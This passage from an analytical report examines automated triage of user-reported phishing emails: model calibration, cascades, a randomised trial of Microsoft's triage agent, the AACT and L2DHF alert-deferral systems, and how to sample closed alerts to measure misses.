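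The test probably understates what such models can do, because they saw only the sender, the subject line and a few features such as a count of spelling errors, not the text of the email. Malik and colleagues ran each model once and had no information on how the dataset's author assigned the labels. An average across all predictions also doesn't show how large the errors were between 2% and 14%, where they would matter most.

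Adjusting a model's confidence scores using labelled emails can make them much better calibrated. In *Trustworthiness Calibration Framework for Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, Ganiuly and Smaiyl (2025) used temperature scaling, which makes all the scores more or less extreme by a single factor chosen on labelled examples. They report calibration errors of 0.030 for GPT-4, 0.034 for LLaMA-3-8B and 0.043 for DeBERTa, a smaller language model they had trained on phishing. These are older models, some of the emails came from old public collections that the models may have been trained on, and the adjustment and test examples came from the same collections. Even an error of 0.03 is larger than the lower edge of the band. When they replaced words with synonyms and changed the punctuation, GPT-4's verdict changed on about 9% of emails and DeBERTa's on 16%.

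Scores that are accurate on test data can still be wrong for a SOC's mail, because researchers often test on equal numbers of phishing and harmless emails. In mail with a 12% base rate of phishing, an email that scores 50% has only a 12% chance of being phishing, provided that each kind of email looks the same as it did in the test data. A SOC that used the uncorrected scores would send analysts the emails scored between 2.3% and 13.5%, whose true probabilities run from about 0.3% to 2.1%, so software should have closed them. The software would delete the emails that analysts should see, because those would score between about 15% and 53%. Correcting for a known base rate takes one line of arithmetic, but the base rate can change quickly.

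A SOC could also ignore the stated confidence and rely on how often each verdict is right. At a 12% base rate, Jev's results imply that an email it classifies as legitimate has a 0.4% chance of being phishing, and one it classifies as phishing has a 26% chance. Neither probability lies in the band, so with the invented costs the software would decide every case. In 1,000 reports, it would remove about 118 malicious emails and 336 harmless ones. A SOC that finds this unacceptable must have a higher value of F in mind. If F were above about 110, analysts would review all 454 flagged emails, which would take more than 110 hours.

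This two-way split shows that scores also need to be detailed enough to separate the emails in the band from the rest. *User-Centric Phishing Detection* (Al Barwani, Amara Korba and Anwar, 2026) had language models rate emails in whole numbers from 0 to 10. If each point meant ten percentage points, only a rating of 1 would fall inside the band. The paper's main result suggests that giving the model more evidence is a better use of effort. When Llama 4 Scout had similar legitimate emails that the same user had received, along with reputation data on links and domains, the share of harmless emails it flagged fell from 12% to 4%. Among the 880 harmless reports in the running example, that would reduce false alarms from 106 to 35. The test used only 500 emails, half of them phishing.

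Checking whether small probabilities are accurate takes a lot of work. If analysts read 400 emails that the software had scored at 3% and found 12 malicious, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 1.7% to 5.2%, a range that includes the lower edge of the band. At 15 minutes per email, this would take 100 hours. The analysts would also have to be more careful than in ordinary review, because if they cleared only 65% of harmless mail, they would wrongly label about 136 of the 388 harmless emails malicious.

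### Cascades of models and people

A cascade puts a second, stronger model between the first model and the analyst. In the version that Fanconi and van der Schaar tested, a small language model answers first. The system accepts the answer if its estimated chance of being correct is high enough and the estimate is fairly certain. If the chance is too low, the case goes to a larger model. If either model's estimate is too uncertain, the case goes to a person. The system calibrates its estimates on 100 labelled examples and sets its thresholds by weighing errors, computing costs and referrals to people. It counts all errors equally, so a SOC would have to change it to weight misses and false alarms separately.

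The tests used multiple-choice questions, and the results were mixed. On easy school science questions, having the larger model check the small model's answers gave 118% more accuracy per unit of extra computing than sending everything to the larger model. The advantage was 38% on harder science questions, and there was no clear gain on two sets of medical questions. When the small model checked its own answers, there was no clear gain on any of the four sets.

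Better confidence signals can reduce the number of cases a cascade sends from its small model to its larger one. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) reports up to 42.5% fewer of these handoffs when the system used the small model's internal signals and a prediction of the larger model's confidence, instead of only the small model's top probability.

For phishing triage, however, cutting computing costs saves little. The most expensive model Malik and colleagues tested cost about 10 US cents per 1,000 decisions. At an assumed wage of $40 an hour, one 15-minute analyst review costs as much as nearly 100,000 of those decisions. A full automated investigation with many look-ups would cost more than a single short prompt, but probably still far less than an analyst's time.

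The larger benefit would be fewer emails in the band. Suppose an email has a 5% chance of being malicious, and a second model catches 92.6% of phishing and wrongly flags 6.8% of harmless mail, as the best version in the *CT0* test did. The probability rises to about 42% if the second model calls the email phishing and falls to about 0.4% if it calls it safe. Either way, the email leaves the band and no analyst has to read it. This calculation assumes that the two models make their mistakes independently. Models that read the same text and come from the same family will often be wrong about the same emails, so agreement between them adds little. A second stage that looks up the sender's history or opens the link is more likely to be independent. Malik and colleagues propose a cascade for phishing but did not build one, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

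A cascade also can't correct a confident mistake at its first stage. If the small model confidently closes 6 of 120 malicious emails, they never reach the larger model or the analyst, and the cascade can catch at most 95% of attacks. *Gatekeeper* (2025) tries to reduce such mistakes by training the small model to spread its confidence evenly across the possible answers whenever it is wrong. That training needs examples of the model's errors, and a new kind of phishing email won't be among them.

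## A randomised trial of closing "not malicious" reports without review

Bono ran a randomised trial with professional analysts to test a triage agent that Microsoft sells. The agent closes reported emails with no second stage to catch its mistakes. Under what Bono calls the resolve-benign protocol, it closes every report it judges not malicious, and analysts see only the rest. His results show how much analyst time the protocol saves and allow an estimate of how many attacks are among the closed reports.

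### What the agent closes and what it leaves open

Microsoft introduced the Phishing Triage Agent in March 2025 and made it generally available that November (Pinkston, 2025, *Microsoft Ignite 2025*). The agent starts when an employee reports an email. According to Microsoft's documentation, it analyses the text, opens links and files in isolation, examines screenshots, consults threat feeds and searches the organisation's other security data. It then closes the report if its verdict is "false positive", or leaves the incident open for an analyst if its verdict is "true positive". It writes an explanation in both cases.

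The agent has only two verdicts, so it cannot mark an email as doubtful. The logistics company's filter apparently left doubtful emails to staff, but this agent closes a report whether its "not malicious" verdict was narrow or obvious. The permissions Microsoft lists let it read mail and manage alerts but not delete messages. People therefore still decide whether to delete a message, while the agent closes reports on its own, even though wrongly closing a report about a live attack usually does more harm than wrongly deleting a message.

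Analysts in some SOCs may have done little triage of these reports even before the agent was introduced. Defender has a built-in rule that resolves alerts about user-reported email, and Microsoft tells administrators to switch it off because the agent does not process alerts already resolved by a rule.

An analyst who disagrees with the agent's verdict can change it and explain why in plain language. The agent uses the explanation only if the analyst chooses to teach the agent. It then turns the explanation into a general lesson, which the analyst can preview before saving, and checks it for conflicts with earlier lessons. The agent uses saved lessons as evidence when similar emails arrive. One of Microsoft's examples is a lesson that emails offering shared files should come only from one named provider. An administrator can later reject a lesson. The agent cannot learn from a wrongly closed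 report, though, unless somebody reads it.

In March 2026 Microsoft renamed the product the Security Alert Triage Agent and extended it to three kinds of identity alert, such as password spraying (trying common passwords on many accounts), and more than 30 kinds of cloud alert. These additions were still in preview when Microsoft wrote its documentation. Microsoft describes it as the same agent, with the same rule for closing false alarms and leaving real threats open. The agent can learn only from email alerts.

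By November 2026 Microsoft was also offering a "Triage Agent" in a wider security platform called Microsoft Perception. Microsoft (2026) claims that the agent can triage about 80% of the alerts in a typical Defender queue, but this figure does not measure how often its verdicts are right. Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* (2026) reports that security teams must approve high-impact actions on the platform. Closing a report changes nothing in anyone's mailbox, so it may not count as high-impact, and a SOC that wants people to approve closures may have to ask for that separately.

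### How the trial worked

Bono randomly assigned 167 analysts from outside Microsoft to three groups and gave each of them 25 emails to judge.

| Group | Analysts | Order of the emails | Information about the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | None |
| Blind | 59 | Flagged emails first | None |
| Aware | 56 | Flagged emails first | Verdict, explanation and typical accuracy |

The emails came from the 93 real reports described earlier, 11 of them malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, but this is limited evidence of how well it catches attacks, because an agent that catches 80% of them would still catch all 11 about one time in twelve. Without any wrong verdicts, Bono also couldn't see how analysts respond when the agent is wrong, so he planted errors.

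To create a miss, Bono took a malicious email, changed the agent's verdict to "not malicious" and attached an explanation the agent had written for a similar harmless email. A fake Microsoft 365 notice, for example, got the explanation for a real one. He made ten misses this way, as well as five false alarms, and each analyst's queue held one of each. Each queue therefore had five emails marked malicious, four of them correctly, and twenty marked not malicious, nineteen of them correctly, which gives a precision and recall of 0.8. Bono told analysts in the Aware group that "malicious" verdicts were right 80% of the time and "not malicious" verdicts 95%.

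Every analyst, including those in the Aware group, judged all 25 emails, although the real product would have closed twenty of them. Bono calculated the effect of the resolve-benign protocol afterwards by combining the analysts' answers on the five flagged emails with the agent's verdicts on the rest. This design shows what analysts would have done with the closed emails, which a live test of the protocol could not. But nobody in the trial worked under the protocol, and analysts who know they will see only flagged emails might read them more carefully or trust the verdicts more.

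The pay rewarded speed as well as accuracy. Bono multiplied each analyst's percentile for speed by the percentile for points scored, and paid $85 to the top tenth and $35 to anyone below the top 30% who had made an honest effort. Analysts averaged 57 seconds per email in the control group and just over 50 in the Aware group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Microsoft's own estimate for manual triage is up to 30 minutes per alert. Part of the gap is reasonable, because the analysts received the screenshots, link tests and attachments ready-made. Even so, the trial measured quick judgements, and analysts with more time would probably make fewer mistakes.

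### Threats found per analyst minute

The main result is the number of attacks that analysts correctly identified per minute of their time. Bono calculated it for two base rates and two levels of agent accuracy.

| Base rate | Agent's precision and recall | Attacks found per minute, relative to control | Share of the gain from the shorter queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1.0 | 6.5 times | 83% |
| 12% | 0.8 | 5.0 times | 78% |
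| 20% | 1.0 | 4.0 times | 87% |
| 20% | 0.8 | 3.1 times | 83% |

The headline figure is 6.5, but the second row is closer to the example of 1,000 reports. At a base rate of 30%, the gain falls to between 2.0 and 2.6 times.

Most of this gain comes from changing the proportion of attacks in the analyst's queue. At a 12% base rate, an analyst who reads everything finds one attack in every eight or nine emails. If the agent flags all the attacks and nothing else, every email the analyst opens is an attack. That alone would make the analyst about 8.5 times as productive. The measured gain is smaller because Aware analysts were slower on flagged emails. The published figures imply that they spent about 1.4 times as long on each one as control analysts spent on an average email.

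To separate the two causes, Bono applied the protocol to the Blind group, whose analysts saw the emails in the same order but without verdicts or explanations. This produced 78–87% of the gain, depending on the scenario. The remaining 13–22% comes from seeing the agent's verdicts and explanations. Any filter with the same precision and recall would therefore deliver most of the benefit, even if it gave no explanations.

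Aware analysts also spent 53% more time on malicious emails than control analysts did. (Only the percentages are usable, because the paper gives times for malicious and harmless emails on a different scale from the overall times.) Bono concludes that the agent helped analysts focus on dangerous mail, but the order of the emails could also explain the difference. Four of the five attacks were always among the first five emails in the Aware group's queue, when people were still getting used to the task, while the control group met them at random points. The Blind group had the same order as the Aware group, so including it could have settled the question, but the paper compares times only for the Aware and control groups.

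Microsoft's marketing omits the words "per analyst minute". Pinkston lists "6.5X more malicious alerts" among the early results, and *Security Copilot in Defender* (cristinadagamah, 2026) claims that the agent identifies 6.5 times more malicious alerts than analysts working alone. That is impossible on the trial's figures, because analysts working alone found 79% of the attacks and even a perfect agent could have found only about a quarter more. Under the most favourable assumptions, recall with the agent was 88%.

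The other advertised figure, a 77% improvement in verdict accuracy, refers to the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.93, mostly because precision rose from 0.42 to 1.00. The precision of 1.00 follows from the method, because under the protocol analysts can raise a false alarm only by confirming one of the agent's, and in this scenario the agent makes none. When the agent's precision and recall were both 0.8, F1 rose by 48%.

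### Two checks in series

Under the resolve-benign protocol, an attack is acted on only if the agent flags it and an analyst then agrees. If the agent catches 80% of attacks and analysts confirm 88% of those, together they find 0.8 × 0.88 = 0.70 of all attacks, compared with 0.79 for the control group. Recall after two checks in series can never be higher than the recall of the weaker check. Precision improves because a harmless email is removed only if both the agent and the analyst mistake it for an attack.

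On these figures, the agent would need a recall of about 90% for the protocol to find as many attacks as unaided analysts who read every report. That is a high standard, since few SOCs have the staff to do so. Bono suggests that some organisations may have spent little time on reported emails because so few were malicious. For a SOC that reads only a tenth of its reports, finding 70% of attacks would be a large improvement.

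However, Bono also makes the stronger claim that the gain in productivity does not reduce protection. He found no statistically significant difference in recall when the agent's precision and recall were both 0.8 (p = 0.497). This p-value means that if the protocol had no effect on recall, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about half the time. Such a result could come from two groups that perform equally well or from a trial too small to detect a difference between them, so it does not show that protection was unaffected.

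The size of the uncertainty shows which explanation is more likely. After adjusting for experience, Bono estimates that the protocol lowers recall by 4 percentage points. That estimate and its p-value imply a 95% confidence interval from about 16 points worse to 8 points better. One of the paper's research questions was whether recall would stay within a narrow band, for example 3 points either side of the unaided level. The estimate falls outside that band, and the interval is much wider. Even if the true difference were zero, Bono would have needed roughly ten times as many analysts to establish that it was within 3 points.

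The difference between the groups was 9 points before adjustment and 4 after. Bono adjusted it because analysts with less than a year's experience had a recall 8 to 9 points higher than the others, and they made up 20% of the Aware group but 31% of the control group. That imbalance would explain only about one point of the reduction. Differences between the more experienced analysts might account for some of the rest, but the paper doesn't break the adjustment down.

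The same doubt applies to his finding that analysts did not rubber-stamp "malicious" verdicts. Aware analysts wrongly confirmed 54% of the planted false alarms, while 48% of control analysts judged the same emails malicious without seeing a verdict. The difference is not significant, though the trial could have missed a moderate effect. A more practical problem is that both rates are high, which makes analysts a weak safeguard against the agent's false alarms.

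### The 880 closed emails

In the running example, 24 of the 880 emails that the software closes are attacks. Bono's planted misses let us estimate how many of these attacks a reviewer would catch.

Each planted miss was a phishing email that the Aware group saw with a "not malicious" verdict and a reassuring explanation. Bono found that 46% of these analysts agreed with the verdict and missed the attack. The control group saw the same email without a verdict, and only 17% missed it. Correct "not malicious" verdicts helped analysts clear harmless mail. Analysts who saw them cleared 86% of those emails, compared with 65% for the control group.

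Applied to the 1,000 reports, the trial's rates give these results:

| Arrangement | Emails analysts read | Attacks found | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts read everything without the agent | 1,000 | 95 | 25 | 311 |
| Analysts read only the flagged emails | 120 | 84 | 36 | 13 |
| Analysts also read the closed emails, with the verdict | 1,000 | 97 | 23 | 133 |
| Analysts also read the closed emails, without the verdict | 1,000 | 104 | 16 | 313 |

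The second row shows the resolve-benign protocol. Its 36 misses are the 24 attacks that the software closed and 12 that it flagged correctly but analysts dismissed. Analysts also cleared 11 harmless emails that the software had flagged, but at the previous section's costs this doesn't make up for the 12 misses. The balance should be better in live use, because analysts have more than a minute to investigate a flagged incident.

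Reviewers who see the verdict catch about 13 of the 24 attacks among the 880 closed emails and raise about 120 false alarms, while those who do not see it catch about 20 and raise about 300. At the trial's pace, reading all 880 emails would take about 14 hours, rather than the 220 calculated earlier.

The verdict mainly made analysts less ready to call an email malicious. It did not make them much worse at the task, since balanced accuracy on these emails was 70% for analysts who saw it and 74% for those who did not. The terms of the trial gave them good reason to hold back. An analyst might believe the advertised 95% and still find an email suspicious. If that suspicion was as reliable as the control group's, the chance that the email was malicious was only about 11%. A correct "malicious" answer was worth four points, so calling the email malicious would earn 0.44 points on average, while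 agreeing with the agent that it was harmless would earn 0.89. If a SOC believes that a miss is twenty times as bad as a false alarm, it should tell its analysts, who might then overrule the agent more often.

Whether to hide the verdict from reviewers also depends on those costs. Reviewers who can't see it find 7 more attacks but raise 180 more false alarms, so hiding it is worthwhile only if a miss costs at least 26 times as much as a false alarm. With the previous section's invented costs, the ratio is 20, and the total cost for the closed emails is about 24,000 without review, 19,900 with review when the verdict is hidden and 17,900 when it is shown. At the trial's own ratio of four to one, not reviewing the closed emails has the lowest cost.

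### Eleven attacks from one company's mail

These estimates come from a small and unusual set of emails. The trial used only 11 attacks, so recruiting more analysts would not have shown how they cope with other kinds of phishing. A different 11 could have produced quite different rates. The confidence intervals in the paper and those calculated here account for differences between analysts but largely omit differences between emails.

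Variation between analysts alone leaves a wide margin of error, because each person judged only one planted miss. The 46% miss rate is 26 of 56 people, with a 95% confidence interval of about 34% to 59%, and the 17% rate is 9 of 52, with an interval of about 9% to 30%. Of the 24 attacks among the closed emails, reviewers who see the verdict might therefore catch 10 to 16, and reviewers who don't see it might catch 17 to 22. There is fairly strong evidence that seeing the verdict makes people miss more attacks (p = 0.001), but the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

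Planted misses are also an imperfect guide to real ones, because the agent had recognised every one of these emails as phishing before Bono changed its verdict. An attack that fools the agent will usually have fewer visible signs of fraud, and people may find it harder to spot too. If so, blind reviewers would catch fewer than 20 in 24. Bono made sure that the borrowed explanations did not obviously contradict the emails, but an explanation that the agent had written for the same email would probably be more persuasive. In that case, more than 46% of analysts would accept it.

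The false-alarm rates are probably too high for a SOC reviewing its own mail. All the emails had gone to Microsoft employees, but the analysts came from outside the company and could not ask recipients whether they were expecting an invoice. The analysts also had to choose between "malicious" and "not malicious" and could not go back to an earlier email. A team that knows its company's suppliers should clear more than 65% of harmless emails, so blind review would take less work.

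Bono works for the company that sells the agent, though he published results unfavourable to the product, including the 46%. He tested a version that predates the general release and expected later versions to be more accurate. That is plausible, but customers cannot know the agent's recall on their own mail without measuring it.

### Checking a sample without showing the verdict

Bono argues against any human review of closed emails. He reasons that analysts who see a "not malicious" verdict usually agree with it, so showing them these emails takes a lot of time and adds little protection. The argument about time is strong. In the running example, analysts would have to read 880 emails to find 13 attacks, and would raise about nine false alarms for every attack they found.

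The argument about protection is weaker. Aware analysts still overruled 54% of the wrong verdicts. Their tendency to agree is at least as much a reason to hide the verdict as to end review, since analysts without it missed far fewer of the same attacks. Bono's Blind group was well suited to testing this, because its analysts judged the same twenty emails, at the same late point in the queue, with no verdict attached. But the paper doesn't report how many planted misses they caught, so the estimate for blind review has to rely on the control group.

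A SOC that doesn't have time to read all 880 closed emails could have analysts check a random sample without seeing the verdicts. This is a poor way to catch attacks. A sample of 88 would contain two or three of the 24 missed attacks. The analysts would find about two of them, raise 30 false alarms and, at 15 minutes per email, take 22 hours.

The better reason to check a sample, as with the logistics company's filter, is to measure how many attacks the software is closing. One quick look at each email is not enough, because reviewers with the control group's error rates would call about 36% of the sample malicious if the software had closed attacks at the expected rate, and 35% if it had closed none. A more experienced analyst would have to investigate the 32 or so emails that the first reviewer called malicious, which would also stop anyone from deleting harmless mail by mistake.

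With that second look, a SOC that receives 1,000 reports a week and samples 88 of the closed ones will have checked 880 after ten weeks and confirmed about 20 attacks. Allowing for the 17% of attacks that blind reviewers overlook, between about 1.7% and 4.2% of closed emails would be attacks. That estimate is precise enough to show that an agent advertised with a 0.5% error rate is doing much worse.

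Analysts should receive the 88 sampled emails in the same queue as the 120 flagged ones. Only about one in 37 closed emails is an attack, and Sawyer and Hancock found that people detect a smaller share of attacks when attacks are very rare. In the combined queue, nearly half the emails are malicious. For this to work, analysts must not be able to tell the two kinds apart, so the SOC also has to hide the verdict on flagged emails at first. It could show the verdict and explanation after the analyst has recorded a first answer, which would keep some of the benefit that Aware analysts got from them.

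Asking Microsoft for a second opinion on closed emails would take less of the analysts' time, but that opinion might not be independent. Microsoft used to rely largely on human graders to assess the messages that customers submit. Since November 2025, according to Pinkston, it has used language models for this, alongside older software and human review.

How much further review is worthwhile depends on the agent's recall, as estimated from the sample. If recall is 80%, a blind review of all 880 closed emails raises about 15 false alarms for every attack it finds. If recall is 95%, only six of the closed emails are attacks, and the same review raises about 60 false alarms for each one it finds.

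## Systems that learn from analysts which alerts to pass on

When analysts check a random sample of closed emails, they measure the software's misses and give it examples to learn from. Two systems from 2025 learn from analysts continuously. AACT predicts whether an analyst would investigate an alert, and L2DHF learns which alerts to leave to an analyst. Both handle general security alerts, such as suspicious logins and network traffic, and their developers tested neither on reported email.

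### How AACT predicts an analyst's decision

*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system that the security company Sophos runs in a SOC serving many customers. Analysts there put alerts that look like real threats into an investigation, which goes to the customer, and close the rest as benign. AACT estimates the chance that an analyst would investigate a new alert.

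Most of AACT's inputs record what analysts did with similar alerts, meaning those that report the same kind of behaviour or involve the same user or machine. AACT calculates the share of these alerts that analysts investigated over the past day, week and month, and the share they labelled malicious. For each kind of behaviour, it calculates these shares both for the customer concerned and for all customers together. It also uses the time since the customer last had such an alert and a few facts about the alert itself, such as how late in a typical attack the reported behaviour occurs.

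A classifier learns from past alerts which combinations of these inputs led to an investigation. AACT closes an alert if the estimated chance of investigation falls below a threshold the SOC has chosen, and analysts get the rest in ranked order. The records of analysts' decisions update within five minutes, so the system can react to a change in those decisions long before anyone retrains the classifier. For example, if analysts have closed ten alerts of a certain kind every day for a month but investigate all ten today, the one-day investigation rate jumps to 100%, the seven-day rate to 14% and the 30-day rate to 3%.

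New kinds of alert are a weak point for AACT. If a customer has never had a certain kind of alert before, AACT sets that customer's investigation rate for it to zero, the same value as for a kind that analysts always dismiss. The classifier has to use its other inputs to distinguish the two.

### AACT on past data and in live use

The test on past data covered six months and 1.2 million alerts. AACT was already running, so Turcotte and colleagues left out the 728,834 alerts it had closed. On the remaining 474,034, a suitable threshold would have closed 34% while missing 1.5% of the alerts that analysts investigated. AACT also did better than a baseline that used only the 30-day investigation rate for each kind of alert.

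A second test used alerts from simulated attacks on eight test networks. AACT missed 9% of the malicious alerts, and the simple baseline missed 12% while closing the same share of alerts. DeepCase, an earlier system that groups alerts for analysts to label, missed 33%, but that figure counts as missed every malicious alert that DeepCase left unscored. It left about 7% of all alerts unscored, and three-quarters of those were malicious. Among the alerts it scored, it missed 6.8% of the malicious ones. In a SOC that passed the unscored alerts to analysts, DeepCase might therefore have missed fewer attacks than AACT.

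In live use, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts in six months and closed 61% of them. Turcotte and colleagues report a false negative rate of 1.36%, which they estimated by sending analysts a sample of the alerts AACT would have closed. Ndichu and colleagues give 2% as the usual limit for such systems. The number of alerts AACT wrongly closed depends on what the 1.36% is a share of. In the test on simulated attacks, the rate was a share of all malicious alerts. If the live rate is likewise a share of all alerts worth investigating, and about 13.5% of alerts were worth investigating, as in the six-month dataset, AACT wrongly closed about 5,700 alerts, or 0.3% of its closures. If the rate is a share of closures, AACT wrongly closed about 26,000 alerts.

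Most of these errors did little harm, because in all but two cases the same event set off another alert that AACT handled correctly. Reported email has less of this protection, since a report may be the only warning a SOC gets until somebody has typed in a password.

### How L2DHF learns when to defer

In *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer*, Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier deferral systems stop learning once they are in use. Their system, L2DHF, keeps adjusting which alerts it defers.

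Four classifiers together give each alert a priority of critical, high, medium, low or normal, where normal means no threat. L2DHF then searches a store of analysts' past verdicts for an identical alert and, if it finds one, uses that verdict. For every other alert, a separate model called the agent either accepts the classifiers' priority or defers to an analyst. The agent bases this decision on that priority and on how closely the alert resembles those that analysts have already put in each category.

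The agent learns by gaining and losing points. When it defers an alert that the classifiers ranked wrongly, it gains 9 points if the analyst finds the alert to be critical, 7 if high, 5 if medium, 3 if low and 1 if normal. It loses 5 points for deferring an alert that the classifiers ranked correctly. It scores 0 for any alert it doesn't defer, even if the classifiers ranked it wrongly.

If only these immediate points counted, deferring a possibly critical alert would be worthwhile when there was more than a 5/14 (36%) chance that the classifiers had misranked it. The review band in the earlier example started at a 2.3% chance that an email was malicious. To make the agent defer at 2.3%, a SOC would have to raise the reward for catching a miss from 9 points to about 212. Jalalvand and colleagues say that users can adjust the points, but their tests used the values given here.

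### L2DHF in simulation

All the results for L2DHF come from simulation. Jalalvand and colleagues simulated 12 weeks of alerts, at about 400 an hour, using two public datasets of network attacks, UNSW-NB15 and CICIDS2017. The datasets' labels served as the analyst's decisions, so the simulated analyst never made a mistake. The analyst had 48 minutes an hour for reviews, each of which took 1 to 4.5 minutes. The study compared L2DHF with the classifiers alone, the agent without the classifiers, and a fixed rule that deferred an alert unless at least three of the four classifiers agreed.

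On UNSW-NB15, L2DHF ranked 97.7% of critical alerts correctly, compared with 86.4% for the fixed rule and 84.1% for the classifiers alone. It misranked 197 critical alerts, compared with 1,154 for the fixed rule. L2DHF's deferrals fell by 37%, from 16 an hour in the first 500 hours to 10 in the last 500, but the fixed rule deferred fewer alerts on this dataset. The store of past verdicts may explain part of the fall, but no test ran the system without it.

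On CICIDS2017, L2DHF ranked 100% of critical alerts correctly, compared with 62% for the classifiers alone. The 100% covers only the alerts that the agent reached before the analyst's time ran out, which were 10% of all alerts and 348 of the 553 critical ones. The other 205 critical alerts kept the classifiers' priority, so about 77 still had the wrong rank, compared with roughly 208 for the classifiers alone. Deferrals stayed at 13 an hour, or about 26,000 in all. The simulated analyst therefore settled about a third of the 77,000 alerts that the agent processed, and it was given the correct answers.

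The L2DHF paper reports "AP accuracy", where AP means alert prioritisation, but it is unclear what this measures. The written formula describes a kind of precision, the share of alerts ranked critical that really are critical. The published error counts instead fit a kind of recall, the share of critical alerts that L2DHF ranked as critical. In their 2026 survey, Ndichu and colleagues warn that the measure is nonstandard and the baselines are undisclosed, which makes L2DHF hard to compare with other systems. They are right that the measure is unclear, but they misread AP as "average precision", and the L2DHF paper does name its baselines.

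### Closed alerts have no labels

Analysts never judge the alerts that software closes, so the software can't learn from its misses. In the running example, it closes 880 of 1,000 reported emails, including 24 attacks, and analysts judge only the 120 it flags. If the next round of training treats the 880 as harmless, the software learns from 24 mislabelled attacks and becomes more confident about closing similar emails. If training leaves the 880 out, it has no examples of the attacks the software misses, and malicious emails make up 80% of the training data but only 12% of reported mail. AACT's training data had a similar imbalance, because analysts had investigated 34% of the alerts kept for training but only 13.5% of the full set.

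AACT's quick updates don't solve this problem. Once it closes a certain kind of alert automatically, no analyst sees those alerts, so a real attack of that kind doesn't change the investigation rates. Sophos therefore needs its sample of would-be closures for learning as well as measurement.

The sample takes equal numbers from every kind of alert, which gives varied training examples but distorts the estimate of the overall miss rate. For example, a system might close 9,900 alerts of a common kind, 0.1% of them wrongly, and 100 of a rare kind, 10% of them wrongly. About 20 of the 10,000 closures would be mistakes, or 0.2%, but a sample with 50 of each kind would suggest about 5%. The SOC can correct this by weighting each kind's miss rate by its share of all closures. Turcotte and colleagues don't say whether they did this for the 1.36%.

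A simple random sample is easier to use. If analysts read 88 of the 880 closed emails, each verdict stands for ten emails and should count ten times in training.

L2DHF gets some of these labels by making random choices. The agent chose at random about 75% of the time at the start of the simulation and about 7% by the end. Some of these choices sent an analyst an alert that the agent would otherwise have accepted, which works like a small audit. In others, the agent accepted an alert it would otherwise have deferred, which is harmless in a simulation but could let an attack through in a real SOC.

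### How many closed emails to sample

Here the miss rate, r, is the share of closed emails that are attacks. The probability that a random sample of n closed emails contains no attacks is (1−r)ⁿ. For at least a 95% chance of finding an attack, this probability must be no more than 0.05, so n must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1−r).

| Miss rate | Emails to sample if reviewers recognise every attack | Emails to sample if they recognise 83% |
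|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 360 |
| 3% | 99 | 119 |

The 83% comes from the analysts in Bono's trial who judged the planted misses without seeing a verdict. If its analysts were equally skilled, a SOC that samples 88 closed emails a week would need about four weeks to detect a 1% miss rate and about ten days to detect a 3% miss rate. At 15 minutes per email, reviewing the samples would take 90 and 30 hours respectively.

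Finding one attack in a sample doesn't show whether the true attack rate is 1% or 3%. If a SOC can tolerate 1% but not 3%, it needs a sample of about 400 and a rule such as tightening the threshold if eight or more are attacks. If reviewers recognise every attack, this rule would tighten the threshold unnecessarily about 5% of the time when the true rate is 1%, and correctly about 90% of the time when it is 3%.

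### Drift and wrong labels

Old labels can also become unreliable because of drift, a change in the mail, the attacks or the organisation that alters what a given sign means. For instance, if a company switches to a new document-signing service, last year's correct verdicts on fake notices from that service may lead the software to flag genuine ones.

According to Ndichu and colleagues, common drift detectors monitor a model's predictions and trigger retraining when their pattern changes. They miss a new attack that gets the same low scores as harmless mail. Tests that mix old and new alerts can also hide drift, because the model then trains on attacks from the period it is supposed to predict. Turcotte and colleagues avoided this on the Sophos data by always testing on alerts that came after those used for training. The L2DHF simulation provides little evidence about drift because its training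 and test alerts came from the same datasets.

Some evidence suggests that fresh labels help. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (2025) compared a fixed model with one retrained daily on the results of investigations. Both detected reverse shells, in which a compromised computer connects out to the attacker and accepts commands. The retrained model found all 43 attacks that the fixed model found, plus 10 more, and raised 77 fewer false alarms. The comparison doesn't show how many attacks both models missed.

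Fresh labels can also be wrong. At the error rates in Bono's trial, analysts who read the 120 flagged emails would label 23 of them harmless, but 12 of those would be attacks. Those 12 labels would train the software to close phishing emails. Analysts with more than a minute per email should make fewer mistakes. However, *SoK* (2022), a review of the use of unlabelled data in threat detection, treats even accidental wrong labels as a form of data poisoning.

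AACT missed two security events entirely, both because of analysts' labelling mistakes. Customers usually report such mistakes before Sophos retrains the classifier, but the wrong label affects the investigation rates within minutes. In L2DHF, a wrong verdict stays in the store and overrides the classifiers whenever an identical alert arrives. Turcotte and colleagues suggest giving more weight to experienced analysts and to verdicts that several analysts agree on. Jalalvand and colleagues suggest having several analysts check a verdict before the system stores it.

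### Choosing which cases to label

A random sample of 50 closed emails from the running example would contain only one or two attacks. Active learning instead picks the cases whose labels should improve the model most. A SOC could leave its screening model unchanged until the pattern of scores shifts, then have analysts label alerts that scored close to the threshold and others that scored high.

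Labels on emails near the threshold show whether it is in the right place, and high-scoring alerts are the most likely to supply examples of real attacks. If 10% of the closed emails just below the threshold were attacks, labelling 50 of them would find about five. But labelling only these two groups would miss a new kind of phishing email that gets a very low score, which a random audit can find. These labels also can't be used directly to estimate the overall miss rate, because they come from riskier cases.

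The advantage of active learning is also uncertain. *SoK* could not confirm that active learning beat random sampling on two datasets, including the phishing dataset δPhish. *STRAL* (2026), which studies the benefits and drawbacks of adaptation in alert screening, involved no human subjects, live attacks or intervention on production systems. A SOC that tries active learning should therefore spend part of its labelling time on a random sample.

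### Agreement with analysts is not accuracy

A system trained on analysts' decisions can learn to repeat their mistakes, and if it is scored on how often it agrees with analysts, each repeated mistake counts as a success. Help Net Security's *Stellar Cyber’s Auto-Triage AI matches human analysts 99.7% of the time* reports a 2026 announcement by the software vendor Stellar Cyber, which claims that its automatic triage reached the same verdict as human analysts 99.7% of the time, over 138,475 alerts and 124 days of customer trials. The company calls the study independent, but the data came from reports that customers submitted at the end of their trials.

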